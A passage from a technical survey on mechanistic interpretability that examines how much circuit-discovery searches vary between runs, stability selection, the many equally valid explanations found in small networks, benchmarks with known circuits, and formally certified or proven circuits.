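To measure the variation, researchers fix all the settings, collect perhaps 100 sets of prompts and run the whole search on each. If a template can generate prompts, every set can be new. Otherwise they can bootstrap, which means drawing n prompts with replacement from the n they have. Each set then lacks about 37% of the original prompts and contains some others more than once. They can also keep the prompts fixed and change one setting at a time, such as the ablation method.

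They compare two circuits by the Jaccard index (shared edges as a proportion of those in either circuit), as Rai and colleagues did. The value expected by chance depends on the circuits' size. It is about 0.001 for two random sets of 68 edges out of 32,000, but 0.18 for two random sets that each contain 31% of a network's edges.

The spread of the circuits' scores also matters. Researchers should score every circuit on the same set of new prompts, so that differences between prompts aren't mistaken for differences between circuits.

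Runs can agree on an incorrect circuit. For example, a program that always returned the same 68 edges, regardless of its prompts, would have a Jaccard index of 1 between runs.

### How much EAP-IG's circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues made these measurements for EAP-IG, the search that ranks edges by averaged gradients. They ran it on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model picks the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. The table gives averages over models and tasks.

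| How the prompts changed | Jaccard index between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from a generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The circuits varied less and matched the model better in GPT-2 Small than in the Llama models.

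The gap between the top two rows is odd, because a bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between new datasets and should give a similar figure. Méloux and colleagues take the low bootstrap figure as evidence that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample, but that sensitivity should also show up with new datasets. For IOI and Greater-Than, they had both a fixed dataset from an earlier study and a generator, so differences in dataset size or variety may explain part of the gap. The paraphrase row isn't fully comparable with the others either, because it leaves out subject–verb agreement.

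Many of the circuits also matched the full model poorly. The program began with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until some path connected the input to the output. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, this gave IOI circuits of 3 to 12 edges, which disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of the prompts. The search used these same prompts, so the circuits might do worse on new ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence about this stopping rule than about circuits that recover most of a model's performance.

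Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and tried seven combinations of settings on the same model. On Greater-Than, six of the seven circuits had nearly the same error, between 19% and 20%, but their edges differed greatly. One had 10 edges and another had 28, and they shared only three. On IOI, two combinations returned the same six edges but reported errors of 69% and 82%, probably because the two runs also used different ablations to score the circuit.

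In another test, the researchers replaced the usual donor signals with random noise in the word embeddings. At high noise levels, the circuits became more stable but performed badly, which shows again that stability alone is a poor goal. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report the average Jaccard index under bootstrapping and the circuit error's standard deviation divided by its mean.

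The overlaps between GPT-2 Small's circuits also clustered around several values instead of one. This could happen if the search kept returning to a few distinct circuits, since two runs would overlap more when they found the same circuit than when they found different ones.

### Stability selection

Reruns can also improve the circuit if researchers keep only the edges that recur. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned this idea into a general method for choosing variables. The analyst repeatedly draws a random half of the data, runs the selection on it and records which variables are selected. The final set contains every variable selected in at least a threshold fraction π of the runs.

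Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested their approach on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, so the shuffled ones could only be noise. A standard regression method, tuned for prediction, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they instead ranked the genes by how often the method selected them, the top four were all unshuffled. With extra randomness in the selection step, all six unshuffled genes ranked above the shuffled ones.

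Under two conditions, they could also limit the expected number of false selections, V. If there are p variables and a run selects q of them on average, then

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

The bound follows from comparing the two halves of a split dataset. If all useless variables are equally likely to be selected, and the method does no worse than guessing, each has at most a q/p chance of being selected in one half. The halves are independent, so its chance of being selected in both is at most (q/p)². A variable selected in a share π of the halves must be selected in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits. The chance that a useless variable does this is therefore at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), and multiplying by p gives the bound.

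For a search that selects 68 of 32,000 edges on average, a frequency threshold of 0.9 limits the expected number of false edges to 0.18, and a threshold of 0.6 limits it to 0.72. If the search selects 1,000 edges on average, the limit at 0.9 is 39. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, and *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) reports that 100 runs are usually enough to estimate the frequencies. If each run tries several pruning thresholds, q has to count every edge selected at any of them.

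It is doubtful that the conditions hold for circuits. The proof requires the useless edges to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not change the probability of the pattern of selections. Suppose that EAP's approximation consistently overestimates the importance of 20 useless edges, so that the search selects each in 95% of the runs. All 20 would pass a threshold of 0.9, even though the formula's bound is fewer than one false edge.

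*Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) tested a version of stability selection that samples variables as well as observations. The corresponding bound held in most experiments but failed in two types of simulated data when each run selected few variables. The paper attributes the failures to violations of the symmetry assumptions.

Shah and Samworth describe a variant in *Variable selection with error control* (2011) that always uses both halves of each split. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that their bounds require neither exchangeability nor a method that beats guessing. Shah and Samworth avoid these assumptions by redefining an error as a variable that enters the final set despite a low probability of selection in any one run. The bounds limit the number of such errors.

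This guarantee suits networks because hardly any edge has an effect of exactly zero, but it applies to the search rather than the network. The search selects the 20 overrated edges with high probability, so they wouldn't count as errors.

Stability selection can also discard a real mechanism. In the toy model with two identical circuits, a search might return C₁ in half the runs and C₂ in the other half. Every edge would have a frequency of about 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 would remove them all. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that an analyst can instead record how often a run selects at least one member of a group. That would solve the problem here only if the analyst already suspects which edges can replace each other.

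The remaining edges may not connect the input to the output, and perhaps no single run returned that combination. Researchers therefore need to score the final set on new prompts, as they would any other circuit.

### Varying the thresholds or the edge scores

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the same idea to the analyst's choices. It starts with an attribution graph, which maps how strongly a network's learned features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The method prunes this graph at several settings and records the share of settings at which each edge survives. Edges that survive at every setting form the core. Those that survive at at least half of the settings, but not all, are labeled "contingent", and the rest are treated as noise.

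If the settings run from lenient to strict, the edges that survive all of them are just those of the strictest setting. Parekh avoids this by using separate thresholds for nodes and edges, and pairing a strict threshold for one with a lenient threshold for the other. In Gemma-2-2B, the core matched a single setting's circuit on all 50 prompts tested with three settings in order of strictness, but on only eight with nine mixed settings.

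The core had about one-fortieth as many edges as all the settings' circuits combined. With the nine mixed settings, it accounted for 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. On 47 of the 50 Gemma prompts, it also accounted for more of the weight than an equal number of edges ranked by influence. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline must have ranked edges by something other than weight, since no set of edges can outweigh the same number of the heaviest edges.

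Parekh got better evidence by copying the core nodes' signals from a prompt with a different answer and measuring how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence.

Parekh says that the survival frequencies come with no formal guarantee about false discoveries, because the settings are a fixed list rather than exchangeable samples. The frequencies also don't measure variation between prompts, since all the settings prune the same graph. If a useless edge mistakenly has a large weight in that graph, it is likely to survive under every setting.

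Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, resampled the prompts as part of their entry in a competition to find better circuits on a public benchmark. They calculated EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrap samples. For GPT-2 Small on IOI, 9.1% of the edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others, as did 6.5% of the edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. A positive score means that the edge helps the model do the task, so these edges appeared to help or harm depending on the sample.

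The researchers averaged each edge's ten scores and kept the edge only if a 95% confidence interval lay wholly beyond a fixed threshold. They calculated the interval's half-width as

1.96 × σ / √10,

where σ is the standard deviation of the ten scores. This interval is too narrow. The standard deviation between bootstrap samples already estimates the standard error of the score, so dividing it by √10 understates the uncertainty by a factor of about three. With a threshold of zero, an edge with no effect would pass more than half the time. More bootstrap samples would make the filter weaker still, because the interval would keep shrinking while the number of prompts stayed the same.

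Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with a new way of assembling circuits and measured how well the circuits did the task. Across six pairs of model and task, the score rose by an average of 0.15 on the validation prompts but 0.02 on the test prompts, where only four of the six pairs improved. The researchers had chosen the combination by its validation scores, and a drop like this is typical of selection bias.

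That score also rewards circuits that do the task better than the model. On a second measure, closeness to the model, the filter alone worsened the validation results for four of the six pairs. In the worst case, Qwen-2.5 on IOI, the distance from the model rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

### Small networks with thousands of perfect explanations

Rerunning a search cannot show how many equally good circuits it misses. To count them all, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested every possible circuit in networks small enough to make this feasible. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

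They ran each circuit alone, with everything else removed, and checked whether it still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that made no errors.

They then looked for logic gates that would explain what each neuron in these circuits does. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the analyst counts an output of 1 or more as "true", but an AND gate if only 2 counts. The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations consistent with the signals of all their neurons, an average of about 536 per circuit.

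Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry out its steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' signals with signals from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly. There were 159 ways to match them to parts of the network.

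As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these counts but didn't remove the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

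These totals overstate the number of serious rivals, because a perfect circuit stays perfect when an idle edge is added, and few researchers would call the result a different explanation. But idle edges can't explain why two different algorithms passed the same intervention test in one network.

More data would not distinguish the 85 circuits from one another, just as it could not distinguish C₁ from C₂ in the toy model. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all 85 circuits give the right answer on each.

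A size penalty would still select one circuit. The XOR network has 18 edges, so a code that lists edges needs about 4.2 more bits for each additional edge, which corresponds to odds of 18 to 1 in favour of the circuit with one edge fewer. In GPT-2 Small, each additional edge needs about 15 bits, and the odds are 32,000 to 1. These odds come entirely from the code and don't depend on how many prompts are tested.

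The network may not use the smaller circuit at all. If C₂ in the toy model had one more edge than C₁, the penalty would select C₁, even though the network runs both. Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by sparsity in their experiments, and question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

They suggest stricter criteria instead, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. In the toy model, C₁ alone would fail this test because C₂ also affects the result of ablating C₁.

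### Different edges with the same accuracy

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can test whether the circuits from separate runs are interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. The researchers divided the words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands.

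They ran ACDC on three independent sets of prompts for each condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits and took about 736 hours of GPU time. In the smallest model, 68% to 73% of the edges found for a condition appeared in all three runs, compared with 21% to 27% in the largest.

Although the edges the search returned depended heavily on the sample, the circuits worked about equally well on each other's prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues divided each circuit's accuracy on prompts from another run of the same condition by its accuracy on new prompts from its own run. The average ratio was between 0.990 and 1.017 in every model.

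The circuits also differed between common and rare words, but hardly more than between runs. In the largest model, the Jaccard index was 0.385 for two runs on the same frequency band and 0.366 for runs on different bands. Edges found in only one condition's circuits were not specialised for that condition. Adding them to the edges shared by all five conditions raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on that one.

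In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. This supports keeping edges that recur, although the rule requires them to recur across conditions, not just across runs.

Whole circuits transferred less completely between bands. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words have more edges. Even so, a researcher who found a circuit on common words and claimed it explained copying in general would have an over-fitted explanation.

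To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those models, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests therefore do not always find transfer, so the near-perfect transfer in the copying task is not simply an artefact of the method.

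The title's claim of "one mechanism" is harder to establish, because equally accurate circuits can give different answers. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Their average accuracies were between 88% and 96%, so circuits with unrelated errors would match in this way on about 79% to 92% of prompts. The circuits seem to fail on largely different prompts, which means each leaves out something the others contain.

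Other evidence suggests a shared mechanism. When the researchers ablated each circuit and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. If the network had contained a separate, complete route outside the circuit, it should have kept some of its accuracy, unless misleading signals from the ablated edges overwhelmed that route. The simplest reading is that the circuits share an essential part and differ in their less important edges. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results don't show whether the model has several independent routes.

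They also found that the scoring method can hide what a circuit lacks. A researcher can keep only the selected edges, or keep every output of each component that has at least one selected edge. The second method restores many edges that the search rejected. When applied to the edges shared by all five conditions, the second method raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest (from 0.12 to about 0.97).

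Those edges are a deliberately incomplete part of each circuit. The effect must be much smaller for the complete circuits, because their accuracy in the four larger models already averaged at least 0.88. Scoring whole components is also reasonable when the claim is about components, as with the IOI circuit, which is a list of heads. The error is publishing a list of edges with a score that also depends on other edges.

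### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues cite philosophers such as van Fraassen and Achinstein for the pragmatic view that an explanation should serve a purpose, such as predicting or controlling a system. On this view, rival circuits needn't be a problem, because two circuits that serve the purpose equally well are equally acceptable.

They describe a recent dispute over alignment maps in these terms. Critics warned that changing a signal along the direction found by such a map can activate a normally dormant pathway, so the explanation would misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that researchers could still use the explanation to predict and manipulate the network's output.

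A realist wants to know what happens inside the network, and incompatible accounts of that cannot all be true. Many researchers write as though there were a single correct account when they refer to "the IOI circuit". But scientists in other fields sometimes use more than one account of the same thing. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

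Researchers can read and change every signal inside a network, which gives the realist an advantage and makes some disputes easier to resolve than the usual examples in philosophy. For instance, joint ablations settle the case of C₁ and C₂. The neuron that outputs 0, 1 or 2 counts its true inputs, so it is neither an OR gate nor an AND gate, and both labels leave out part of what it does. Describing it as a counter removes the conflict, but an analyst who resolves every conflict this way may end up with a description as complicated as the network.

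Pragmatists can't ignore rival circuits either. If researchers disable C₁ to stop a model from doing something, the behaviour can continue because C₂ still works. Rivals that agree on the tested prompts may also make different predictions about other phrasings. Researchers who make a pragmatic claim therefore have to state what they want to use the circuit for and test it in that use.

How much a circuit's uniqueness matters depends on how the claim is worded. The claim that a set of edges is enough to copy a word from earlier in the prompt can be true of several circuits at once. But a single run of ACDC on Pythia-1.4B would not support the claim that the model uses the edges from that run to copy words, since most of them would probably be missing from at least one of the next two runs.

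## Models with known mechanisms, and circuits with proofs

Rerunning a search shows how much the circuits it finds vary, but not which of them is right, because nobody knows the true mechanism of a network like GPT-2 Small. Researchers can instead test their methods on networks they built to contain a known mechanism. They can also prove that a particular circuit has a stated property.

### Building a network around an algorithm

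Lindner, Kramár and colleagues introduced Tracr in 2023. It compiles programs into transformers from RASP, a small language whose operations match a transformer's. A step that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head, and a step that processes each position separately becomes an MLP. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks, unlike trained ones, have mostly zero weights and signals, and that their features never share directions, whereas features in trained networks often seem to. A search method could therefore do well on compiled networks and fail on realistic ones.

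Gupta and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to carry out the compiled programs. They assigned each step of a program to particular components. During training, they ran the network on one input, replaced the signals of the assigned components with those from a second input, and made the same replacement in the program. They adjusted the weights so that the network's output matched the program's. If the replacement value was a count of three, the network was trained to output the answer for a count of three.

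This procedure never replaces the signals of components without an assigned step, so those components can contribute to the computation undetected. To prevent this, the researchers also replaced these signals and penalised any change in the output. They trained each network until it passed both replacement tests on every validation example.

The collection has 86 networks. One contains a simplified IOI circuit with three steps (detecting the duplicate name, inhibiting it and copying the other name), each assigned to a whole layer.

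Even these mechanisms are known only for certain interventions. Only the circuit's components affected the output when Gupta and colleagues replaced signals with donor or average signals, but other components also did when they used zeros. They concede that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

### Grading a search by its edges

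When a network's true edges are known, researchers can count the mistakes a circuit search makes. Suppose a network has 68 true edges and a search returns 80 edges, of which 60 are true. Its precision is 75% (60 of 80) and its recall is 88% (60 of 68). Researchers can use these two measures to grade any rule for choosing the circuit's size. For example, they could apply BIC, extended BIC and a fixed tolerance to the same ranking of edges, then compare how many false edges each rule includes and how many true edges it misses.

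Researchers grade the ranking itself with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. A ranking with a high AUROC can still have low precision. In a network with 68 true edges and 32,000 false ones, a score of 0.99 means that, on average, 320 false edges rank above a true edge.

Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of their networks. ACDC beat a method that learns masks over whole components (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons on hand-made circuits had found little difference between the two. ACDC also beat plain EAP, but did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. The researchers take this to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 networks are too few to show that the two methods are equal.

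The result for EAP conflicts with Syed and colleagues' comparison on hand-made circuits, which favoured EAP. One possible reason is that the gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, perhaps because the researchers had trained the networks until they matched the program perfectly. EAP relies on a gradient at a single point, so its low score may be due more to how these networks were trained than to a weakness in EAP.

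### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, test circuit searches on one network trained to contain a known IOI circuit and on four ordinary language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They score each search on the first network by AUROC. The true edges in the other four are unknown, so they measure faithfulness there.

The benchmark tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plots faithfulness against size. The circuit–model distance is the area between this curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. Public leaderboards rank the methods, and the final score comes from a private test set. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public test or training prompts. The table gives some of the benchmark's original results for IOI.

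| Search method | AUROC, known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 Small | Distance, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Ablating each edge in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | Not run |
| EAP, average signals | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| EAP, donor signals | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blending internal signals | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
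| Learned masks | 0.74 | 0.03 | Not run |

The two kinds of score rank the methods differently. Ablating each edge in turn gave the best distance in GPT-2 Small but ranked the known edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effects of ablating single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many together. EAP with average signals did well on the known edges but had a poor distance in GPT-2 Small, partly because the test there used donor signals and so favoured circuits found with them.

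Small gaps in the AUROC column may mean little. Random scores should get about 0.5 but got 0.44, which suggests that the network has so few true edges that a handful of them could change a method's rank.

The distance also depends little on how well small circuits perform, because circuits with at most 2% of the edges account for only about 2% of the area. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and everything at 5% would have a distance of 0.034, about the same as EAP-IG's in GPT-2 Small. Researchers who want a circuit of a few hundred edges need to look at the curve itself.

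In these first results, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all the tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a later competition. Nikankin and colleagues' entry used such a filter, but most of its gain disappeared on the test prompts.

A separate part of the benchmark grades alignment maps. In the competition, maps with nonlinear steps scored substantially higher than the original baselines. These gains would be more convincing if the same maps failed on random networks.

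### What does not carry over to ordinary networks

Gupta and colleagues found that the weights of InterpBench networks had a similar distribution to those of naturally trained networks. When they ablated the components that ACDC rejected, the accuracy of InterpBench networks also followed that of natural networks more closely than the accuracy of compiled networks did.

But the networks are small and each performs one task. The IOI network has six layers of four heads, which gives about 1,100 edges when counted the same way as GPT-2 Small's 32,491. A search therefore has far fewer chances to include a useless edge by luck. A selection rule that works at this size may need a much stricter threshold in a larger network.

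The training also removes much of what makes ordinary networks hard to explain. It penalises any effect on the output from components outside the circuit, so backup heads and rival circuits are less likely to form than in ordinary networks. Geng and colleagues also found lower misranking rates in InterpBench networks than in language models.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in these simple networks will not give faithful results in the largest language models. EAP may be a counterexample, because it did poorly on their 16 networks but found faithful circuits in Llama-3.1 8B. Failure on a benchmark network is therefore a reason to look for the cause before rejecting the method.

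### A faithful circuit without the published heads

When the mechanism is unknown, researchers often compare a new circuit with a published one. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for IOI in GPT-2 Small. Their software library, CircuitKIT, provides a common interface to many search methods. They ran six of these methods once each. Their reference was 15 of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, and they measured recall as the share of these 15 heads that appear among a method's 15 highest-ranked components.

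| Search method | Faithfulness, donor signals | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Recall of published heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60% |
| EAP-GP (a variant of EAP-IG) | 1.000 | 0.217 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% |
| IBCircuit (learned masks) | 0.490 | 0.709 | 33% |
| CD-T (contextual decomposition) | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% |

Hsu and colleagues' CD-T method had the highest score under zero ablation but recovered none of the 15 published heads. EAP scored 0.883 and recovered nine of them.

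One reading is that CD-T found the wrong components and that measuring faithfulness did not reveal the error. EAP's agreement with the 15 published heads is very unlikely to be luck, since 14 heads picked at random would include only one or two of them. Wang and colleagues also provided independent evidence for the published heads by studying what those heads attend to and copy.

Alternatively, the published circuit may be incomplete. It is a human finding, and it contains only heads because Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running. Of CD-T's top 15 components, 12 were MLPs, so it could have recovered at most three of the published heads. Three heads picked at random would miss all 15 published heads about 72% of the time. The zero therefore shows that CD-T ranked the MLPs highly, but it is only weak evidence of how well CD-T ranks heads.

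The faithfulness and recall columns also describe different sets of components. At the setting used, CircuitKIT keeps 70% of the components, or about 109 of GPT-2 Small's 156 heads and MLPs. CD-T's faithful circuit therefore has about 97 heads. It would include about ten of the published heads even if CD-T had ranked the rest at random. Nobody has shown that the model can do the task without the published heads.

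Several of the paper's faithfulness scores are exactly 1.000 and none is higher, even though faithfulness can exceed 1, so the software may have capped them. A cap would hide any circuit that outperforms the model. The ranking of the methods also depends on the ablation, since EAP beats CD-T when the ablation uses donor signals. A fairer comparison would rank heads and MLPs separately, test circuits of 15 components, and run CD-T on a network with a known IOI circuit.

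Seth and colleagues also tested how useful the methods' rankings were by removing the lowest-ranked 30% of heads and MLPs from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and measuring how much of its accuracy on yes-or-no questions remained. IBCircuit's ranking preserved 99% of the accuracy, while CD-T's preserved 50%, about the same as a random ranking. Across ten rankings, those with higher faithfulness tended to preserve less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). This result comes from one model and one task, and the researchers report that the direction of the relationship changes between tasks.

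### Certifying a circuit over a whole region

A test on samples leaves a margin of error, which grows if the researchers searched a large pool of candidates. A proof that covers every case leaves no such margin, however large the pool. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verification software to find circuits with such proofs.

They certify two properties. A circuit is input-robust if, with everything outside it held at fixed values, its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every image in a region around a few reference images. An image is in the region if it differs from one of the reference images by at most ε in every pixel. A circuit is patching-robust if its output on the reference images stays within δ of the full network's when the rest of the network is set to any values that some image in the region could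 produce.

To check input robustness, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that takes a single image and returns both outputs. The verifier then calculates, layer by layer, limits on each signal that hold for every image in the region. If the limits on the difference between the outputs are too loose, the verifier divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

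The search starts from the full network and considers each component once, removing it if the verifier can certify the circuit without it. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search but tested each removal only on the reference images, usually three per circuit. They then checked how many of the resulting circuits were robust over the region.

| Task | Components | Size, tested on samples | Share that were robust | Size, certified | Time to certify |
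|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits needed at most about three more components on average, and all of them were robust. The comparison favors certification, since a search that uses three unaltered images has no information about altered ones. Testing each removal on a few hundred altered images would take little time and probably narrow the gap in robustness.

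Within the region, there is no sampling error, and the number of circuits the search considered does not matter. But the region covers only tiny changes to a few images. For the digits, ε was 0.01, much less than the difference between two people's handwriting. A claim about how the network recognises sevens in general would still depend on a sample of sevens.

Wider regions required larger circuits. With ε at 0.05, the digit circuits averaged 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so they barely simplified the network. Some of this growth may come from the verifier, which was limited to 45 seconds per query and could not resolve every case. Requiring patching robustness also led to large circuits for the photographs, with the certified circuits keeping an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters.

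The digit network has 10,479 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 Small. Verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues say that transformers remain a major challenge.

### Proving that a circuit is small

Researchers prefer small circuits, but "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of these meanings with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Six components feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, v₄ and v₅ both output the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. Because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network outputs x₂.

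| Kind of minimality | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

(The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, is also locally minimal, so the table uses all six.)

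Stronger guarantees take more tests. For GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges, a binary search could find a quasi-minimal circuit in about 15 tests. One pass over the edges takes 32,491 tests. Repeating the pass until no edge can be removed guarantees local minimality but takes up to 528 million tests.

A single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the toy network, because v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test of input and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, and any mixture of signals from different inputs must be one that some single input could produce. Ordinary networks will rarely meet the second condition exactly, because later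 signals depend on earlier ones.

Finding the smallest circuit is harder still. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case of many such problems in time polynomial in the network's size, even for simple networks made only of MLP layers. Many of these problems are also hard to approximate. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be easier, but they explain why search programs use shortcuts that can miss the smallest circuit.

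Hadad and colleagues' algorithm for finding the smallest circuit looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. Suppose removing component A breaks the network, and so does removing B and C together. Any faithful circuit then needs A and either B or C, so it has at least two components. If the verifier certifies the circuit made of A and B, that circuit is as small as a faithful circuit can be.

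The algorithm tests single components first, then pairs and larger groups. After each round, it computes the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set found so far. Even if that set fails certification, its size is a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. The researchers ran the algorithm on the digit network, testing groups of up to three neurons, of which there are 4,991. In some runs, the ordinary one-pass search had already found a circuit as small as the lower limit. GPT-2 Small has about 5.7 trillion groups of three edges, so the algorithm would need drastic shortcuts there.

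### Compact proofs

A proof can also measure how well researchers understand a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their main example is a one-layer transformer that reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, and outputs the largest. Running the transformer on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

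A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once, which requires knowing something about the mechanism. In this network, the attention head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. If a proof establishes how strongly the head favours the largest number in the worst case, it can cover together all the lists that share that worst case. The result is a lower bound on accuracy, such as a guarantee that the network gives the right answer on at least 90% of lists.

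The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. A proven bound cannot be too high by luck, as a faithfulness score can. A wrong explanation gives a weak bound or none. The best of 102 valid bounds is still valid, so choosing it causes no selection bias.

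The main obstacle was that small, unstructured errors accumulated. An explanation typically describes a weight matrix as a simple structure plus a remainder. The remainder may hardly matter on most inputs, but because it has no pattern, a short proof must allow for its worst possible effect. These allowances add up across the steps of the computation, so the proof guarantees an accuracy far below the network's real one.

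*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The proof took about a third of the time needed to check every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. The researchers could not get a useful bound using only earlier explanations of these networks. Those explanations may have been correct in what they described, but they left out too much to account for the networks' accuracy.

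### What a proof leaves open

Even a proof that a circuit is the smallest doesn't show that the network uses only that one. In the toy XOR network, v₁ alone is the smallest circuit, but four pairs of components (v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅) are also faithful on every input and subset-minimal. The order in which a search considers components can also determine which circuit it certifies.

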